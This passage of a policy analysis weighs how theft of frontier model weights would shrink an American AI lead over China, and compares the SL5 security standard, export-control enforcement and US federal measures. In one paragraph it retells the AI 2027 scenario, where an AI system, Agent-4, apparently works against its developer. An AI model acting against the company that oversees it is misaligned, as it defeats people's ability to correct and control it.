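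The scenario's other numbers roughly agree with that. OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic progress 25 times as fast, and DeepCent's makes it ten times as fast. AI 2027 assumes that about half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. AI doesn't speed up the growth in compute, so OpenBrain moves at about (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13 times the ordinary pace and DeepCent at (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times. r is then 5.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.42.

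If the theft cut the gap to two months and r was about 0.5, the gap should have grown by roughly three months between February and August, but in the scenario it is still two months in October. One reason is that a spy keeps sending OpenBrain's methods to Beijing until August. OpenBrain is also accelerating, so the same difference in ability takes it less time to cover. Those two months may be worth one or two years of progress at the ordinary pace.

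In *AI 2027*, the theft also shortens the time OpenBrain could pause. In September its safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it until they can test it further. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. By the formula, OpenBrain could stop for about four months, whereas its old six-month lead would have allowed a year. China has not overtaken OpenBrain by this point, but the theft has given opponents of a pause their best argument.

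The scenario's Chinese compute share is plausible. It is about twice the share Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned, but close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China. The scenario's timing is more doubtful. Its authors say 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts at publication, and their median dates were somewhat later.

### One theft or several?

Critics of the scenario thought it naive to expect China to manage only one or two thefts. The scenario's authors have said the choice was a toss-up. They settled on one theft partly because the company and the government could quickly make a second attempt slower and harder. They also thought a follower only two or three months behind would gain too little from another theft to justify the trouble.

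Under the formula, a theft moves the follower forward by the current gap minus the sum of g and d. Just after a theft has cut the gap to two months, another on the same terms would gain the follower nothing. Six months later, with r at 0.5, it would gain three months. As the leader's extra chips rebuild its lead, they therefore make the next theft more tempting.

If China stole a model every six months, the gap would vary between two and five months. The leader would regain its original six-month lead only if it could keep thefts at least eight months apart. Just before each theft, it could in principle pause for ten months, but a thief who gets in every six months would probably steal the paused model too.

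The argument that a second theft would be much harder depends on somebody noticing the first. It also depends on limits to outgoing traffic, which will protect less if thieves can compress the weights or if developers make more of their progress by further training smaller models. But the scenario leaves time for only a few major models before OpenBrain has very strong security. A thief who needs several months to prepare has few chances in a contest that lasts a year.

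Stealing weights cuts the gap once, but repeated theft of know-how would also affect how fast the gap grows afterward. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, describes new ideas as multipliers of compute. Stealing a training method that makes chips twice as productive could raise r for as long as the method is useful. A country that stole both weights and know-how would start closer to the leader and fall behind more slowly.

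### Does theft wipe out the lead?

Khanna's warning that China could wipe out the American lead with one click is close to right about the day of the theft. For the warning to hold, g + d must be near zero, which means the thief takes the leader's best in-house model and gets it working almost immediately. The leader then could not pause at all without falling behind.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that stealing unreleased models could speed up Chinese research enough to bring long-term parity. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and so get around the chip controls.

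Even a perfect theft would not be enough for long-term parity. If g + d is zero and r is 0.5, the leader is six months ahead again after a year. The gap stays closed only if r is close to 1 or China keeps stealing. A stolen research model doesn't obviously bring r close to 1, because the leader has the same model and more chips for experiments. Distilling the model reduces the compute needed to run it, but the leader can distil it too. The article's argument is much stronger if research soon depends more on clever ideas than on experiments, so that chips stop mattering.

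Heim seemed to agree with the pessimists in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024. He called stealing weights a shortcut that reduces or even removes the need for chips, and said that such leaks "completely" undermine export controls. He also said that a country with ten times as much compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees. Both statements can be true if, after a theft, the controls no longer limit who has today's model but still partly limit who can use it widely and build the next one.

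### Can compute rebuild it?

The more optimistic view is that chips will restore the lead. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which RAND republished in May 2025, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the American advantage in total compute would matter more. The prediction about models was too pessimistic. In April 2026, Kyle Chan's written testimony for a House committee still put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, and test results show a similar gap.

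Heim's broader argument doesn't depend on that prediction. In the ChinaTalk interview, he explained how a chip shortage gets worse over time. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, which leaves it with less data and less revenue to buy more chips. Stealing a model doesn't give a developer the customers that come with it. Chan attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls.

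AI Futures Project calculates that a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. By that estimate, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would do little to make up for missing chips. The same bottleneck would limit a thief who stole the weights of a brilliant AI researcher. These figures come from the group's own modelling of systems that don't exist yet, and a weaker bottleneck would bring r closer to 1.

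The optimists' argument also requires enough time for the leader to rebuild its lead. At an r of 0.5, the leader takes eight months to get back to a six-month gap. If AI is already speeding up research and the dangerous period lasts less than a year, most of that period could be over by then.

The more serious problem for safety is that compute rebuilds the lead only while the leader uses it to develop more capable models. A company that pauses this work and puts its chips into safety research gives up the advantage for as long as the pause lasts. Heim and AI Futures Project offer good reasons to think that America would stay ahead after a theft if it kept developing more capable models, but this is less reassuring for anyone who wants it to pause.

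### Would a theft make the leader race?

The formula assumes that a theft wouldn't change the leader's behaviour, but it could. Suppose an American company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, mainly for commercial reasons. China steals the model, and the US government then imposes strict security on the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China can now do AI research much faster too, so Washington pushes for systems far smarter than people to stay ahead. With strong security from the start, the US would have had a bigger lead and a better negotiating position.

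Uncertainty about the follower makes this worse. Suppose the leader could build a decisive system in eight months at full speed. A thief with a fifth of the chips would probably need 40 months from the same starting point, but the leader can't see inside the Chinese project and fears it might need only five. Without the theft, the follower would first need at least 12 months to match the leader's current model, so it would need at least 17 months in total. The leader could spend nine extra months on safety and still be sure of not losing. After the theft, the leader might lose even at full speed, although its best guess is that it would win by almost three years.

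This argument assumes that the leader will speed up after a theft. It will do so only if it knows or suspects that the theft has happened, and if it fears losing the race more than it fears an accident.

Some people think theft could calm a race instead. Rivals who don't know what the other side has may assume the worst, as nuclear powers do when they can't count each other's warheads, and theft could reduce that uncertainty. A developer whose rivals can quickly copy its models may also see less reason to rush. If both effects were strong, it might be best for major countries to have access to each other's models.

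The comparison with counting a rival's warheads is weak, because copying a model gives the thief the model itself as well as information about it. The thief also learns about the leader's progress, but the leader, who has to decide whether a pause is safe, learns nothing about the thief's. Supervised access to each other's systems could provide some of the same reassurance without handing over the weights, if each side could verify that it was seeing the other's best model. That condition is hard to meet, but supervised access is still a better basis for restraint than leaving the weights unprotected.

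### Do leaks make chip controls more valuable?

People who expect theft can still support chip controls. AI Futures Project argues that algorithms leak so easily that neither country can keep a large advantage in them for long. That leaves chips as the main difference, and the group says it can't think of anything more important to an American lead than enforcing the controls. Anthropic likewise calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI.

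The simple formula supports a weaker claim. Suppose the controls lower r from 0.75 to 0.5. After a year, they have added three months to the lead, with or without a theft. Those three months are a larger share of the lead after a theft (three of eight months, rather than three of 12), but the controls add less to a possible pause. If the leader stopped at that point, the controls would have lengthened the pause by about nine months with a theft and by 12 without one.

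Theft makes the controls more valuable in absolute terms only if a stolen model makes each Chinese chip more useful. That seems likely for models that do research. Suppose a country with the stolen model could progress at 90% of the leader's speed with plenty of chips, but at only 50% with few. After a year, the gap would be about three months without controls and eight with them. The controls would then add nearly five months to the gap instead of three.

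The United States could tighten the controls after a theft, but chips already in China would keep working, so much of the benefit has to come from restrictions in place before the theft. The controls would also do little to stop hacking and weapons work that requires running only a few copies of a model.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. He suggested that American developers or the National Science Foundation could encourage research in areas where the US advantage over China is likely to last. If that advantage is compute, this would mean favouring methods that work well only with very many chips, so that a thief without them would gain less. But developers choose methods mostly for how well they work, and a method that also needs few chips appeals to everyone, including the company that invented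 it.

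## Can the weights be secured in time, and at what cost?

No developer can switch to SL5 today, because some of its protections have to go into buildings and chips years in advance. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), members of the non-profit SL5 Task Force, set out a first draft of those early steps in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force wants American developers to be able to withstand a top state's highest-priority operations by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate that protection within six months of deciding to. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators worked on the technical side. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to following the standard.

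### What the standard requires

The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines in a single building. The enclave is part of a larger network with no outside connection. All training and inference with the protected model happen in the enclave, which runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed, so researchers can't try out code there as they write it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too big for the limit has to leave on encrypted drives.

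Any research experiments the protected model designs run outside the enclave but still on the isolated network, so the model's instructions have to cross the boundary and count toward the data limit. If a million AI researchers each sent out one page of text an hour (about three kilobytes), the total would be 72 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all that capacity would have a two-terabyte model in four weeks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning and doing more processing inside the enclave.

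The draft concentrates on what a company has to plan years ahead:

- **Buildings.** The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows.
- **Chips.** AI chips must encrypt what they send one another and keep the weights hidden from the computer that hosts them. Chipmakers have to design this in before they finalise a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of it.
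- **Staff.** A company sorts every job into one of five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a state, because companies can't use government records and powers. They also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. For now they forbid direct network links between enclaves, which could stop a company from training one model across several sites. They mention carrying updates between sites on drives once a day as a speculative alternative.

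### Is there enough time?

Dean estimates that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months if the US government made it a top priority. His scenario includes AI systems that outperform human security experts, so a company starting today would probably need longer. The estimate also starts from level 3, which Anthropic probably hasn't reached by his definition.

The 27 people who answered Dean's question about theft at the Berkeley workshop also answered two about SL5:

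| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| With a budget above $100 billion and top defence priority, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The first statement combines legal pressure with practical help, so the answers don't show which of the two the participants thought was missing. Answers to the second suggest that most participants didn't think money could make up for a lack of time. That fits the standard, since the right features can't be added to a chip later.

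In Dean's second session, ten participants gave a 42 percent chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. That looks optimistic, because *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. According to the standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 team is building mock data centres with frontier developers. MATS, a research training programme, also gives 2028 as the target.

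Even if the task force succeeds, activating SL5 would take six months, about as long as the whole American lead. A company that waits to start until it has a research model worth stealing would leave that model poorly protected for most of the time it matters. To avoid this, the company would have to start before it finished training the model, when it might not know how good the model would be.

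### What security costs the leader

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for lost productivity, though they want developers to stay competitive. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought that government clearances took too long and that few frontier engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, which makes ordinary clearances even harder to get.

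How many sales a developer would lose by securing a model depends on how it uses the model. Thiergart left open whether a developer could serve customers at all under SL5. The standard's protected network has no systems that the public can reach, so a company that sells a model over the internet needs a less protected copy outside that network. A developer gives up much less by isolating a model that it uses only for its own research. States also have the most reason to steal such models, and Thiergart and colleagues treat protecting a company close to automating its research as a main use of the standard.

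Security measures that slow research also shorten the lead. If they make the leader 5 percent slower for a year, the leader loses 0.05 × 12, or 0.6 months. In the earlier example, a theft cut the lead by four months, from six to two. The measures therefore make up for this loss if they reduce the year's chance of such a theft by at least 0.6 ÷ 4, or 15 percentage points. If stronger export controls had first widened the lead, so that a theft would shorten it by 12 months, a reduction of 5 points would be enough.

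| Slowdown from security | Lead lost in a year | Break-even cut in theft risk, if a theft costs 4 months | Break-even cut, if a theft costs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 6 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 15 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 30 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 60 points | 20 points |

The figures for a four-month loss make a 20 percent slowdown hard to justify, because the chance of theft may be well below 60 percent to begin with. But a government planning a pause might accept a slowdown that the table doesn't justify, since it can plan around a small, known loss but not a theft it hasn't discovered. Some of the delay may not be a loss, because developers can also use the time for safety work. Anthropic put off training its next model this autumn to work on security and alignment together.

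A company that hardens its defences alone bears this cost while its American competitors don't. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, calls this a race to the bottom. It adds that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm a theft could do, so it has too little reason to prevent one. The country may also gain little from one company's effort, because a state can steal a nearly equal model from a competitor. Requiring the same security of every developer near the frontier would solve both problems. RAND found that the nuclear, chemical and health care industries have security regimes because the bodies that set them up thought market forces weren't enough.

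Starting early should also make security less disruptive. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post, argues that engineers lose more productivity if their company waits until security is critical and then forces a rushed system on them. Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using them all, which he says would not in itself slow AI progress. He expects the final step, full-scale SL5 data centres, to cost tens of billions of dollars, though he doesn't separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data centres.

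### What Washington has done

The closest thing to a binding federal rule on protecting weights applies to AI that the Pentagon buys. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for such systems and make its contractors follow it, according to *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026). The framework is to cover weights, source code and training methods, with strict requirements for highly capable models. A research model that the Pentagon never buys would apparently fall outside it, even if its developer sells the Pentagon something else. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from October for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

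Most other federal measures are voluntary. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to work with developers against hackers and insider threats, and for technical standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who thinks the president couldn't have gone further without Congress because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models.

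The NSA could also become the main source of security advice. Under a Senate bill, it would write a playbook on threats such as weight theft and insiders, according to SC Media. It would have to consult the leading developers and several other agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA's AI Security Center would do the work and recommend protections for weights. The center's knowledge of state hacking should make its advice better than what companies can get elsewhere, but they would still have a commercial reason to put security off.

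Two proposals in the House would do more to expose weak security. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) classes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control of the model. A duty to report such incidents would help a government that is relying on a lead, but it would not reveal thefts the developer hasn't noticed. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how well developers protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

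The White House accord of 29 September adds outside checks but is voluntary. Signatories promised internal controls, a team to test those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common testing method or auditor. The accord's controls mostly concern what a model might do, including hacking other systems, rather than theft of the model. An auditor could also test how well a company protects its weights, but a company could apparently satisfy the accord without aiming for any particular security level.

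### Why export rules don't stop thieves

The US government has had more success stopping developers from sharing their models than making those models secure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The department later lifted the order.

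The order worked because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law. Thieves ignore licensing rules, and the weights stayed on the same kinds of servers whether or not customers could use the models. Withdrawing a model may even make it more attractive to steal, since Chinese developers can no longer distil it. The repealed 2025 rule on exporting weights also couldn't restrain thieves.

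Export rules could still help indirectly. A licence could require secure storage for weights that a company sends to a data centre abroad, and the law could punish an employee who passes them on. A rule that covers foreigners inside the United States could also reduce the number of employees with access to the weights. But it would exclude people by nationality rather than by the risk they pose, so it would miss an American who takes a bribe. And Thiergart thinks developers may have foreign researchers in critical positions whom they can't replace.

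### Objections to tighter security

Strong security can make a model's dangers harder to discover. In an isolated laboratory, fewer people would see a model behave badly, and those with the most sensitive access would be under stricter agreements, some of which would still bind them after they left. Outside researchers would find it harder to test the model. Most of these drawbacks come from secrecy about research and results, and a company can tell the public what a model did in a safety test without publishing the weights. The standard also lets a company choose less demanding building rules if it wants to protect only weights and encryption keys. Auditors could work inside the secure area, although each would be another person a spy could try to recruit.

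Greater state involvement also gives the government more control. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, already sees the administration's power over models as a de facto licensing system. It accepts that the executive branch should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Government-run data centres would need similar limits, because officials who control the building could also control who uses the model.

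The effect on China is harder to predict. Nevo wants the government to own the SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories. Beijing could reasonably take this for a military programme and speed up its own. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes government involvement as probably necessary but risky. Weak security can also intensify the race, since a theft may push the leader to hurry. Thiergart adds that rivals have more reason to sabotage each other as AI takes over AI research, and a developer well protected against sabotage can slow down with less fear. The government could instead supply threat intelligence, help with vetting and test the defences without owning the data centres, which would probably alarm Beijing less.

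A few of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even if they are right, SL5 might still be worth having, because security needs to protect a model only until China has one as good. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would make a two-terabyte file take 200 days to copy. If China were 200 days behind, the thief would finish at about the time a Chinese developer caught up anyway. Compressing the file or carrying out a drive would be quicker, but any defence that delays a theft by three months preserves up to three months of the lead.

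### Chip enforcement or security?

Nobody has published a comparison of what an extra dollar buys in each. A rough comparison in months is possible, using the rule that a tenfold disadvantage in compute puts a follower one to two years behind. If China's compute falls from A to B, its lag then grows by:

T × log₁₀(A ÷ B), with T between 12 and 24 months

Smuggled chips make up 16 to 22 percent of China's compute, depending on whether ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's smuggling figure is right. Removing all of them would add about one to two and a half months to China's lag. Removing the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would cut China's compute by about 36 percent and add two to five months. Preventing the theft in the earlier example would preserve four months of the lag.

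These figures overstate what enforcement would achieve. Officials can't remove smuggled chips that are already in China, and they won't catch every new shipment. Chinese developers would also recover some of the lost ground by following American ones. The expected benefit of security is also less than four months, because security saves that time only if a theft would otherwise have happened. If better security lowers the chance of theft from 50 to 25 percent, it saves one month on average.

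Enforcing export controls doesn't slow American research, but chipmakers and foreign data centres lose some sales, and the government has to pay for investigators and inspections. The new rule on remote access might therefore add several weeks of lead at fairly low cost, if BIS can enforce it. Some first steps to secure the weights are also cheap, such as giving fewer people access to them and limiting outgoing traffic. These probably achieve more per unit of effort than the last steps to SL5, which require new buildings and new chips.

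The value of enforcing export controls also depends on progress in securing the weights, and vice versa. If enforcement widens the lead from six months to 12, a theft that cuts the lead to two months erases ten months instead of four, so every reduction in the risk of theft is worth two and a half times as much. Enforcement is easier to postpone because BIS can change a rule in months, while a company that leaves security features out of a data centre it is building now may not be able to add them by 2028.
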